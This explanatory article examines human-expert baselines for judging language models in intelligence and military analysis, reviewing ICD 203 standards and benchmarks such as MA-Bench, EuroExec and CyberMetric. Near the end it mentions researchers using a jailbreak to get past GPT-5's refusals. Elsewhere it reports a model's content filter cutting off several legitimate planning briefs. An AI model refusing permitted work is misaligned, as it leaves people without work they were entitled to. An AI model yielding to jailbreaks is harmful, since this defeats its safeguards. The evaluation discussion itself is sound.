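# Human-expert baselines for judging whether language models are ready for intelligence analysis

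## Intelligence analysis, benchmarks and human-expert baselines

A human-expert baseline is the measured performance of qualified people on the same tasks as an AI model, scored the same way. Intelligence analysis is the work of turning secret and public information into assessments for a government. Baselines matter in this field because US agencies have begun to give parts of the work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether a model is ready for some part of the job depends on how well it does that part and on how well the people who do it now would perform with the same material.

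### What an analyst does

In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or go and look at its missiles, so an intelligence service gathers the information and interprets it for them. Textbooks describe this work as a cycle of five stages: collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, dismisses the cycle as a leftover from a time when information was scarce. The cycle is probably too neat, but it does show that the analyst usually works between the people who collect the reports and the people who act on the conclusions.

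Suppose a defence ministry asks whether a neighbouring government will close its main port to foreign ships this spring. An analyst has four reports. In an intercepted phone call, a harbour official complains about new orders. A human source says the minister has already decided to close the port. A satellite image from ten days ago shows normal traffic, and a newspaper carries the government's denial. The reports conflict, and any of them could be outdated, mistaken or planted.

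The analyst asks how each source could know what it claims to know, then considers what might explain all the reports together. The closure might be real, a bluff in a trade dispute, or a few weeks of repairs. Each explanation makes some of the reports expected and others surprising. Colleagues object, and the analyst may look for more information. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, treats this sensemaking as central to the job, and includes in it airing dissent and building consensus as well as weighing rival interpretations. The ministry may finally receive a single page that states the main judgment, how likely the closure is, and how confident the analyst is in that estimate.

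Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence in that judgment depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst with excellent sources inside a divided cabinet could have high confidence that the odds of closure are about even.

### The tradecraft standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, has written rules for what a good assessment looks like. They are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203. ODNI's public summary, *IC Analytic Standards*, traces the standards to 2007 and lists June 2023 as the date the director last approved them.

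The directive sets five broad standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. The fifth standard is that it must follow nine tradecraft standards, which in plain words are these:

1. Describe the sources, including how good they are and what might be wrong with them, such as age, bias or deliberate deception.
2. Say how uncertain the main judgments are, and why.
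3. Keep reported information apart from the analyst's assumptions and conclusions.
4. Consider other plausible explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what the reader needs to know, and spell out the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message first and contrary evidence in view.
7. Say whether the judgment differs from earlier analysis, and explain any change.
8. Be accurate, and don't dodge hard judgments for fear of being wrong.
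9. Use maps, charts or pictures where they help.

On the second point the directive is unusually specific. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must take the words from one of two sets, and each term stands for a range of probabilities:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
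| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A product that mixes the two sets of terms needs a disclaimer. The probability ranges vary considerably in width, which matters for scoring these judgments later. Two analysts can both correctly write "likely" when one means 56 percent and the other means 79. The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two.

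The sentence "Sources indicate with high confidence that the port will likely close soon" breaks the standards. It does not identify the sources, it combines a confidence level with a likelihood, and it presents the analyst's own conclusion as though the sources had reported it. It also can't be shown to be wrong, because "soon" has no end date.

A version that meets them might read: "The government will probably close the port to foreign ships before 30 April, a judgment that rests on one official with direct access to the draft order and assumes that the minister keeps the president's support." The confidence level would go in the next sentence. No single sentence can satisfy all nine standards, so the bluff, the repairs and any change from last month's assessment still need a paragraph.

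A careful reader who has the product, the underlying reports and the earlier analysis can check most of the standards straight away. The eighth, accuracy, usually can't be checked until the forecast date, such as 30 April, has passed. A test that marks only the writing measures something different from one that marks only the outcome, because a well-made assessment can turn out wrong and a sloppy one can turn out right.

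The agencies already rate their own analysts' work in this way. ICD 203 requires each agency to regularly review its products using the standards as the core criteria, and ODNI, which has a rating scale for this purpose, has evaluated hundreds of finished products from across the community. These ratings aren't a ready-made human baseline, because each product answers its own question from its own set of reports and its rating can't be compared with a model's ratings on different questions.

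### Benchmarks, and four jobs for experts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare different systems. Some tasks, such as "Which of these four reports contradicts the satellite image?", can have a reference answer, which the makers of the test treat as correct. A written assessment of the port question has no single correct text, so for tasks like that the makers usually write a rubric, a list of specific requirements against which a grader marks the product. The rubric might require the assessment to give a likelihood in the directive's terms and to mention the age of the satellite image.

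An expert grader is a specialist who grades answers but does not produce competing ones. For a baseline, a trained analyst is someone with formal training and working experience in producing the kind of assessment being tested. The same person may be qualified for both jobs, but the job they did in a particular test is what counts. Experts commonly do four different jobs in these tests.

A retired analyst who writes the port problem and assembles its four reports makes the test more realistic, and may well include a contradiction that only a careful reader will catch. But having an expert write the test doesn't show how many working analysts would catch that contradiction in their ordinary work.

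Experts can write the reference answers for a benchmark. This is perhaps the easiest of their roles to mistake for a baseline, because it provides a human answer to set beside the model's. But the reference answer gets full marks by definition, since answers are marked against it. Its writer may also have had a week to work on it, a colleague to argue with, or knowledge of what eventually happened. Treating it as a human score of 100 percent would credit analysts with a performance that nobody measured.

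Intelligence analysts can grade a model's work, but spotting the flaws in someone else's assessment is a different task from writing a good one against a deadline. A panel of expert graders makes the model's score more believable, but it doesn't show how analysts would score on the same task.

Experts can also take the test themselves, and only this produces a human-expert baseline. Trained analysts who have not seen the answers get the same question and four reports as the model and write their own assessments under stated conditions. The graders then mark all the assessments against the same rubric, preferably without knowing which ones people wrote.

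A benchmark could therefore employ fifty specialists in the first three jobs, truthfully describe itself as written, answered and graded by experts, and still contain no baseline. It could add one by having new analysts take the existing test and the existing graders mark their answers, though this would not be cheap. The person who planted the contradiction can't be one of these analysts, at least not on that question.

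### What agencies use language models for

Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports that a national security memorandum of June 2026 directed US agencies to buy AI faster and work more closely with commercial suppliers, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, planned to begin a reorganisation in October that includes a centre for AI. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, said that the CIA would take "smart risks" and correct its course as it went, but that good intelligence will always need human judgment.

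Officials often say "AI", which covers everything from image recognition to chatbots, and they rarely describe a tool in detail. Separating four uses helps because a mistake does different damage in each, and each would need its own baseline.

Triage means sorting a large inflow to decide what a person should look at. The NSA's language programme identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, which lets analysts pick through millions of intercepts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The agency wants to do more of this, and its cybersecurity chief expects AI to get through work that now takes days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The serious error in triage is passing over a report, because quite possibly nobody will ever open it. A human baseline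 would require analysts to sort the same material as the system.

Summarising condenses material that somebody has already chosen. Osiris, the CIA's generative AI platform, does this with open-source intelligence (OSINT), which comes from publicly or commercially available information. All 18 US intelligence agencies use it, according to Collins (2026) in *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. A summary can fail by omitting a report that conflicts with the others, or by including something that no report contains. The second failure worries the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing, who put a research question to outside scholars in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The staff think that summaries of everything the agencies know on a topic are too useful to ignore, but point out that a language model may invent its sources and may answer the same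 request differently twice, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did that. They ask how anyone could verify that such summaries comply with ICD 203.

Drafting goes further, since the model writes part of the assessment. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced plans for AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analysis software. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to review, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts" (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director has similarly said that AI tools are meant to enhance analysts, not replace them (GovCIO Media, *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*).

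Final judgment, the decision about what the agency believes and with what likelihood and confidence, is mostly reserved for people. It's less clear that drafting and judging will stay separate in practice. Key judgments are the conclusions of an assessment, so a draft of them already takes a position on whether the port will close, and the analyst who edits the draft starts from that position. Pfaff argues more broadly that a model that helps frame the problem and suggest hypotheses becomes a co-author of the reasoning, and that an analyst short of time may accept its text with little scrutiny. Pfaff also argues that AI cannot think, partly because a language model will deny being able to reason if asked. That is poor evidence, since what a model writes about itself need not match what it can do, but the concern about framing doesn't depend on it.

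Some intelligence products have reportedly gone out with no human author. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that in June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, described a label for products that "no human hands" had touched. The label shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only handled the distribution. These are imagery products, though, and nothing in the article suggests that a language model used reasoning to reach an assessment.

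Ellis said in the same April speech that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts of the report differ. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) took this to mean a report "written without human involvement". The event's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project, called it "AI-assisted" in its recap, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a considerably weaker description. An attendee's blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), credits the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources. If so, the document may have passed on collected information without any analytic judgment, but a single blog post is weak evidence for that attribution.

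None of these four accounts gives the report's subject, names the model that wrote it, or says whether anyone graded it or whether an analyst worked from the same material. The CIA was evidently willing to let AI write an intelligence report, but how it would have compared with an analyst's version is unknown. Pfaff, writing two months after the speech, listed how to validate machine-sourced judgments among the questions that current tradecraft rules are not equipped to answer.

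## What a benchmark score cannot show without an analyst's score

Published benchmarks describe their tests in far more detail than the CIA has described its AI-generated report, but many also don't report how people would have scored. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this omission matters, partly because the team was careful about most other things. The team tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the step in military planning in which a staff works out what its problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for training them.

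This is planning, not intelligence analysis, but the skills overlap considerably. The staff reads many reports, some of which conflict, and has to separate confirmed facts from other people's assessments, much as ICD 203 requires of analysts.

### How MA-Bench works

The benchmark consists of ten invented crises set in real places. For each crisis, planning experts wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents, including an order from higher headquarters, an intelligence summary, lists of forces and the commander's first guidance. The packets range from about 36,000 characters to about 243,000, roughly the length of a short novel.

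In the Gulf Guardian scenario, Russia and China have vetoed a United Nations force to protect Cuban civilians, and the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. The staff must plan for the no-fly zone and also for regime change, which nobody has yet approved. The experts deliberately left gaps in the packets, so some reports are unconfirmed and some figures are inconsistent across sources.

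At least three times for each crisis, each model received a whole packet in a single prompt and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another language model then graded the briefs against expert-written rubrics. The team had checked this model's grading against that of four planners.

The ten rubrics hold 1,257 yes-or-no items, of which 1,100 describe something a good brief should contain and 157 describe mistakes it should avoid. Each item also has a label for how a reader would reach the answer. Stated items, such as the president's declaration of the no-fly zone, appear outright in one document. Synthesised items require the reader to combine several facts. Inferred items appear in no document. For example, a Gulf Guardian brief should point out the tension between protecting civilians now and planning for regime change, and keep the two separate.

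Items carry different weights. A requirement is worth 9 points if missing it would break the analysis, 5 if missing it would seriously weaken the analysis, and 2 if it is a useful nuance. A mistake costs 5 points if the staff could recover from it and 9 if it is critical. The formula is:

Score = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) ÷ (points for all requirements)

A small rubric might have three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one critical mistake that subtracts 9 points. A perfect brief scores 16/16, or 1. A brief that misses only the 2-point requirement scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that meets every requirement but contains the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44. A brief that meets no requirements and contains the mistake scores −9/16, or −0.56.

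The researchers also report a simpler figure, the share of items a brief gets right, in which avoiding a mistake counts as a right answer. The best model got 62 percent on this measure. These are some of the results, with a row added for the people who do the job now:

| | Items right | Weighted score | Mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (best) | 62% | 0.574 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 58% | 0.540 | 4.1 |
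| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 0.514 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 0.485 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B (lowest) | 38% | 0.302 | 4.5 |
| Human planning staff | not measured | not measured | not measured |

Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, which excludes four smaller related models, briefs met 58 percent of the stated requirements, 49 percent of the synthesised ones and 33 percent of the inferred ones. Models did best at carrying forward the limits on the operation (72 percent) and worst at working out what information the commander would need for later decisions (31 percent). A keyword count attributed about 60 percent of the missed requirements to plain omission and under 2 percent to incorrect or unsupported statements, but it couldn't classify 28 percent of them.

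The last row of the table is empty because the planners in the project graded briefs but wrote none. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that packets from real operations are too sensitive and that a team of planners would need at least a week to write one brief. The researchers therefore used their experts' time on the rubrics.

### What 62 percent leaves open

The rubric has no natural pass mark, so 62 percent can't be read as a weak pass, as it might be at school. Even a blank page would get about 12 percent of the items right, because it avoids every listed mistake.

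If a trained staff worked from the same packets, kept to the same 3,000 words and scored 50 percent, the best model would be doing better than the people it might assist. If the staff scored 95 percent, the model would be missing more than a third of the items on a test where people miss very few. MA-Bench's measurements are compatible with either result. The researchers write that every brief lacks at least two fifths of "the determinations a planning staff would require". That is fair, since planners wrote the requirements, but people often require more of a document than they would manage to include themselves.

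The fall from 58 to 33 percent is just as hard to interpret, though it holds for every model. It may mean that models can find facts but struggle with judgment, but inferred items may also be harder for everybody. If analysts scored 90, 80 and 65 percent on the stated, synthesised and inferred items, the models would trail by about the same margin throughout and would have no particular weakness in judgment. If analysts scored 90, 88 and 86 percent, the models would be particularly weak at inference, and an agency might reasonably let them extract facts while people drew the conclusions.

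Even identical totals don't show whether a model and a staff miss the same items. If both get 62 percent and miss the same items, a reviewer from that staff probably won't notice what the model left out. If they miss different items, each can supply what the other missed.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 960 questions about images to 153 people and 20 models. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the questions that most people got wrong even after reading the question first and looking at the image for as long as they liked. The researchers suspect that people couldn't make out small details on their screens. The models' errors were spread across many kinds of question. Answering questions about images is very different from planning briefs, but the result is a reason not to assume that people and models find the same things hard.

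The MA-Bench rubrics may also require more than good briefs contain. They list 1,100 requirements across ten crises, or about 110 per crisis, which leaves a 3,000-word brief about 27 words for each. A writer can meet some of them in passing, but others need a sentence or two of argument. One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian failed an item because it referred to "willing regional partners" and never named the seven governments involved, although it three times cited the paragraph that lists them. The researchers argue that a staff would need the names to plan. That may be right, and another of the model's briefs did name all seven. A dozen briefs by experienced planners could show whether they would name the governments or cite the paragraph instead, as the model did.

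The word limit explains only part of the shortfall. Without it, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 7,100 words on average, but its weighted score rose by only 0.078. So the model either misses many of the requirements or identifies them but leaves them out as not worth including. Human briefs would also show which requirements professionals consider worth the space.

### When human work serves as the answer key

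Collecting those briefs would be expensive, but it may not have to take a team a full week. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students did a mission analysis in about five hours with little help from AI, while two others built a set of AI agents and finished in two hours. A classroom exercise is no substitute for a joint staff's week of work, but this one suggests that researchers could collect human briefs on a shortened task fairly cheaply.

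The experiment did not produce a baseline, however, because the students' brief served as the answer key. The article rates the AI brief as 60 percent "equivalent" to the human one, or 90 percent excluding the slides that needed maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. An exact match would have been 100 percent, so any improvement on the students' work could only count as a difference. According to the article, the AI team's problem and mission statements were in fact clearer than the students'. Graders could have avoided this problem by marking both briefs against a separate rubric, such as one of MA-Bench's.

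### EuroExec

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had experts answer some of the benchmark's questions. The benchmark has 413 business problems of the kind a European executive might face, written by 47 people with experience of such cases. Experts graded answers from six models without knowing which model had written each one. They gave each answer scores for general quality and checked it against a list of five to ten points written for that question. An answer counted as solving the problem if its quality scores averaged at least 3 out of 5 and it covered at least 60 percent of the points on the list.

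The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 57 percent of the 413 questions. Experts answered only 33 of them and solved 92 percent of those, while Fable 5 solved 39 percent of the same 33. The gap on the shared questions is therefore 53 points, rather than the 35 points between the experts' score and the model's overall score.

The design helped the experts in two ways, so that doesn't necessarily put them even further ahead. The people who wrote the expert answers had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for, and the models didn't. These writers also had to keep rewriting each question or its checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, covered no more than 60 percent of the points on average. This took about 30 attempts per question. The process probably removed points that a language model tends to raise unprompted, and it included no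 check on whether a second expert would raise the remaining points.

One question, for example, is to write a one-page memo to the board of a German grocery chain, recommending one of three growth plans. The checklist's eight points include the political risk of job cuts and an estimate of capital spending for each of five years, broken down by component. With only one page, good advisers might disagree about whether to include both.

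The scores fit this explanation. On the 33 shared questions, the experts and Fable 5 were fairly close on general quality, at 4.33 and 4.04 out of 5, but far apart on the checklists, at 95 and 55 percent. The experts' lead is probably real, because graders who didn't know the source of an answer ranked the expert's first 74 percent of the time, but its size is much less certain. The expert answers show that a person can satisfy the checklists, which nobody has shown for the MA-Bench rubrics. A baseline would need answers from other executives who haven't seen the checklists.

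A fairer comparison could also show people doing worse than the models. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in a US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools drew up tactical courses of action faster and with fewer errors than military professionals did. Air Force training doesn't usually cover scenarios like the one in the experiment, so the professionals may have been working outside their expertise. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a missing human score would be high.

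### Borrowing an exam

Evaluators can sometimes use a standard that people already have to meet instead of creating a new baseline. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), faculty panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's oral exam on strategy, which its students, mostly senior officers, take after their core courses. The examiners used the same questions and rubric they use for students. All four models passed, and six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students.

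This is more informative than a bare percentage because the college has a good idea of what a pass means for an officer. But the comparison is loose. It relies on the examiners' impressions of past students, and every examiner knew that the candidate was a machine. Some sessions lasted only about 15 minutes. The models may also have had a lower pass mark, because a student needs at least a B in each of three categories, whereas ChatGPT passed on its combined grades despite receiving at least one B-minus.

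Any borrowed exam also leaves many abilities untested. The college can take these for granted in an officer who passes after decades in the army, but not in a language model. Boyce and colleagues accept much of this point, and say that the exam result does not show that AI has the judgment military work requires.

### The RAND and Virginia tests

Two other benchmarks concern tasks closer to an analyst's daily work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, tested whether models can judge claims about published reports. The models sorted each claim into one of six categories of truthfulness, which distinguish problems such as unsupported assertions and partial inaccuracies, and were right 48 to 54 percent of the time. According to RAND's summary, such systems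 might need modification and further testing before they can reliably support high-stakes policy work.

Random guessing among six categories would get about 17 percent, so the models did much better than chance. RAND's summary gives no human score for comparison. People had a substantial role in the project, but they used it to refine and correct claims that AI had drafted. The missing score matters more here than it would for a true-or-false test, because two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a claim is partly inaccurate or merely unsupported. If policy analysts matched the answer key only 55 percent of the time, the problem would be with RAND's categories rather than the models.

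The other benchmark comes from the University of Virginia and tests whether models can describe a time series, a set of measurements taken over time, such as daily share prices. NSPDI's *Testing Time* (2025), a summary from the university's national security institute, recommends the benchmark to intelligence agencies for measuring an ability vital for operational use. The summary mentions no comparison with analysts.

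The underlying paper, *BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025), tested models on tasks such as choosing the right description of a time series from four options. The best model chose correctly 73 percent of the time for share prices and 98 percent for the heart rates of newborn babies. The main results include no human score. Instead, the researchers "posit" that a successful model should get close to 100 percent.

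That standard seems plausible for clear patterns but less so for the share prices, where each series has only 12 points and the crowd workers' descriptions are two to nine words long. A phrase that short could fit more than one series. The researchers drew the wrong options from very dissimilar cases, which should help, but people might still score 99 percent or 80 percent, and 73 percent looks much worse against 99 than against 80. Human annotators did grade 340 model-written descriptions, but in a separate task.

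The experts and other people in these projects did quite different jobs:

| Test | What people did | Human score on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MA-Bench, by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Planners wrote packets and rubrics, and graded a sample of briefs | None |
| EuroExec, by Arnal and colleagues | Business experts wrote questions and checklists, graded all answers, and answered 33 questions | 92% on those 33, from the questions' own authors |
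| Staff college trial, in Small Wars Journal | Students wrote the brief that served as the answer key | 100% by definition |
| War College exam, by Boyce and colleagues | Faculty asked the questions and graded the answers | No new score; examiners compared models with past students |
| Policy reports, by Abdurahaman and colleagues | Researchers refined claims that AI had drafted | None in RAND's summary |
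| Time series, by Sen and colleagues | People wrote some of the descriptions, and annotators graded a sample of the models' | None in the main results |

### How common the gap is

As part of their study of image questions, Kang and colleagues reviewed reports on 101 benchmarks for models that handle both pictures and text. Fifty-two had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested, and only one report stated a time limit.

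*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, found human baselines to be less common. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks it examined from leading conferences up to 2024, 32 percent compared their results with a human baseline. Practice may have improved since then. Neither figure is specific to intelligence work, and these reviews could count a benchmark as having a baseline even if the people who took it were not experts.

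Kang and colleagues also found that a human score can mislead unless researchers record how they obtained it. People answered 67 percent of the image questions correctly when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. They answered 81 percent correctly when they read the question first and took as long as they wanted. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the lower score, but only six beat the higher one.

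### What a test can do without a baseline

A benchmark with no human score can still be worth running. According to the lay summary of *BEDTime*, the test lets researchers compare models directly, see where they fail and track progress. None of these uses requires a human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, also allows for the omission, but has developers explain why a human comparison would not be appropriate or feasible. MA-Bench includes such an explanation.

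Comparing models is the easiest case because a missing human score doesn't change their order. An agency that has already decided to buy a drafting tool mainly needs this comparison. MA-Bench clearly separates the top of its table from the bottom, though not each model from its neighbours. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes per brief but met fewer requirements than Muse Spark 1.3, a trade-off that a single ranking would hide. A buyer who worries more about false statements than omissions might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

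Reviewers can also use a breakdown of the scores to decide where to look. Models met 72 percent of the requirements on the limits of the operation but 31 percent of those on what the commander still needs to know, so someone checking a model's brief should probably spend more time on the second. This works only if the reviewer can spot what is missing, and finding out whether they can requires a human score.

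Some requirements are fixed, so a model can fail them no matter how well or badly people do. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its 50 MA-Bench briefs, including all five on a crisis called Jagged Anvil, so a staff facing that crisis would have had no complete brief from the model. An agency could also forbid drafts from presenting a moderate-confidence judgment about who carried out an attack as an established fact. A model that does this breaks the rule even if tired staff officers do it just as often, although the agency would then need to address the officers' mistakes too. This counts as a critical mistake in MA-Bench, and across all the benchmark's critical items, the models made the mistake being tested for 28 percent of the time.

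## Choosing the analysts and matching their working conditions

Anyone who wants a human baseline has to decide who will take the test and what they may use during it. These choices can change the human score substantially. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and singled out one comparison as striking. On *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), a test of cybersecurity knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91.25 percent and human experts averaged 72.24 percent. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the test is still a good case study because the team published every participant's score and experience.

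### Whose average was 72.24 percent

CyberMetric consists of 10,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, on subjects such as cryptography, network security and disaster recovery. GPT-3.5, an even older OpenAI model, wrote them from published standards, books and research papers, and people and other models then weeded out the faulty ones. There are also smaller sets of 2,000, 500 and 80 questions. Thirty volunteers answered the set of 80 from memory through an online form, which takes an expert 40 to 60 minutes. The team excluded two of them for cheating. The rest did much better if they had worked in cybersecurity for longer:

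| Cybersecurity experience | People | Average on the 80 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 5 | 85.8% |
| 5–10 years | 4 | 76.3% |
| 1–5 years | 10 | 69.8% |
| All with experience | 19 | 75.3% |
| None | 9 | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | – | 96.3% |

Tihanyi and colleagues give an average of 72.24 percent for the 19 experienced participants, more than half of whom had been in the field for five years or less. That figure seems to be an arithmetic slip. The 19 listed scores average 75.3, but leaving one of the two scores of 58.75 out of the sum and still dividing by 19 gives 72.24.

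GPT-4o's 91.25 percent comes from the 2,000-question set. Palmieri and colleagues write that the experts took that set too, but only the 80-question set was given to them. On those 80 questions, GPT-4o scored 21 points higher than the experienced participants as a group and 10.5 points higher than those with at least ten years of experience, and it got six more questions right than the best individual. The survey is right that GPT-4o did better than the experts, but the size of the lead depends heavily on who counts as an expert.

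### Which people

Which people to test depends on the claim. The 19 are a reasonable sample for the claim that GPT-4o knew more textbook cybersecurity than many people who work in the field. Their scores are weak evidence about cyber threat intelligence (CTI), the analysis of who is attacking computer systems, how, and what defenders should do, because none of CyberMetric's nine subject areas covers it. The model will look better than it should if the people tested are less able than those the claim describes, and worse if they are more able. For example, superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction, would set too high a bar for a claim about ordinary analysts.

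Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) are clearer than most about which analysts models should match. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, they tested models on security incidents and argued that a model should first perform at least as well as a junior analyst in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. But they took this standard from websites that train junior analysts, not from junior analysts' scores. The best model completely solved 8 of 25 incidents, and we can't tell from the list of training tasks how many a typical junior analyst would solve.

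Years of experience are easy to record, and the CyberMetric averages suggest that they matter, but they are a crude measure. Two people with one to five years in the field scored 87.5 and 86.25 percent, about as well as the ten-year veterans. The type of experience may matter more, since someone who has spent fifteen years breaking into computer systems for clients may never have written a threat report. Testing nine subjects also lowers the human score, because most specialists have to answer most of the questions outside their own subject, whereas in an office the cryptography questions would go to a cryptographer.

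Tihanyi and colleagues recruited through social networks and contacts at universities, research institutions and large consulting firms. People who volunteer for an 80-question exam may be keener than their colleagues, which would raise the human score, or they may have more free time. In an agency, managers who nominate participants will probably pick their best analysts, while a call for whoever is free that week could bring in weaker ones. Drawing names at random from the people who do the job avoids both problems if most of those selected agree to take part.

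Motivation is harder to get right. Little seems to have depended on the volunteers' results, so some of them may have been guessing by question 70. Low effort lowers the human score and makes the model look better by comparison. Paying for correct answers should help, but it also gives people a reason to cheat, and two CyberMetric participants cheated even with little apparently at stake. They scored 87.5 and 83.75 percent, which was suspicious because they had no cybersecurity experience. Both admitted using GPT-3.5, and 92 percent of their wrong answers were the same as the model's. The same scores from someone with ten years' experience would have attracted much less suspicion. Undetected cheating moves the human score towards that of the model people used, which would have raised it in this case. Testing people in a supervised room prevents most cheating.

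A baseline can also come from individuals or from teams. Colleagues and editors challenge an intelligence assessment before it reaches a policymaker, so the score of an analyst working alone understates what an agency can produce. A lone analyst's first draft is still the right baseline if the model's draft would go through the same review. If the agency wants to send out the model's text unreviewed, the fair comparison is with the reviewed product, because a lone analyst's draft would make the model look too good.

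Finally, evaluators must decide whether to compare typical performers or the best ones. The comparison of 91.25 with 72.24 is between the best of 25 models and an average person. The 25 models averaged about 64 percent on the 80 questions, which is lower than the experienced participants' average. Some asymmetry is reasonable, because an agency can give everyone the best model but can't assign its best analyst to every task. Comparing a model with the top human scorer has a different drawback, because whoever comes first on one test was probably also a bit lucky. A team that wants to compare a model with elite analysts should choose them before the test, based on their past work.

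An average score also doesn't show how often serious errors occur. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), human experts and a leading language model wrote code for the same data analysis. The experts did better on average and their results varied less. An agency might accept a slightly lower average from a dependable system, so a baseline should report the spread of scores and the size of the worst errors for both the experts and the model.

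### What they work with

CyberMetric required both people and models to answer without help. This probably put the volunteers at a disadvantage, because they had to remember the standards behind the questions, while the models had trained on enormous amounts of public text that very likely included many of them. One of the five questions the volunteers found hardest was which document contains the recommendation for elliptic-curve cryptography, which somebody at work would look up in a minute.

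A rule against consulting references makes people look worse than they are at their jobs. Tihanyi and colleagues describe an earlier test of programming knowledge, CodeApex, in which GPT-4 at least matched people who worked from memory, while people who could consult references beat every model. A test meant to inform a decision about intelligence work should give both models and analysts the resources they would have on the job, which for analysts include search engines, databases and their own notes.

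A model should also be tested under the conditions in which an agency would use it. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the work of Microsoft's threat analysts, first alone and then inside a system that searches for further material and checks technical details against outside databases. The system raised the share of attack techniques that OpenAI's o3-mini identified correctly from 35 to 42 percent. Comparing a well-equipped analyst with a model alone would therefore underrate the product that an agency would install. A test can also overrate the product. GPT-5 refused some of the tasks set by Jajodia and colleagues, who got around its safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its rules. This shows what the model can do, but an agency that wouldn't use a jailbreak in its daily work should count the refusals as failures.

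Analysts and models need the same documents, in a form they can read. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gave models real threat reports as page images, and the models answered 43 to 53 percent of the questions correctly. With the text extracted from the pages, they scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher. If analysts had read ordinary PDFs while the models got images, the comparison would have favoured the analysts by roughly that much.

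Test documents can also be unrealistic if none of them are deceptive. Analysts have to cope with planted reports, and they aren't necessarily good at it. Palmieri and colleagues describe a study in which ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe fake threat reports written by a small language model as real ones. Palmieri and colleagues also found no automated OSINT system that its developers had tested against deliberate deception. Leaving deception out raises the scores of both analysts and models, and favours whichever group is more easily deceived.

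Time limits clearly affect how people perform, as in the image study described earlier. Analysts at Microsoft say that a single incident usually takes them several hours, so a one-hour test would underrate them and a week with no other duties would overrate them. The sensible limit is the deadline they normally face. There's no need to slow the model down to match, since its speed is one of the reasons for using it, but speed should be reported separately from the quality score.

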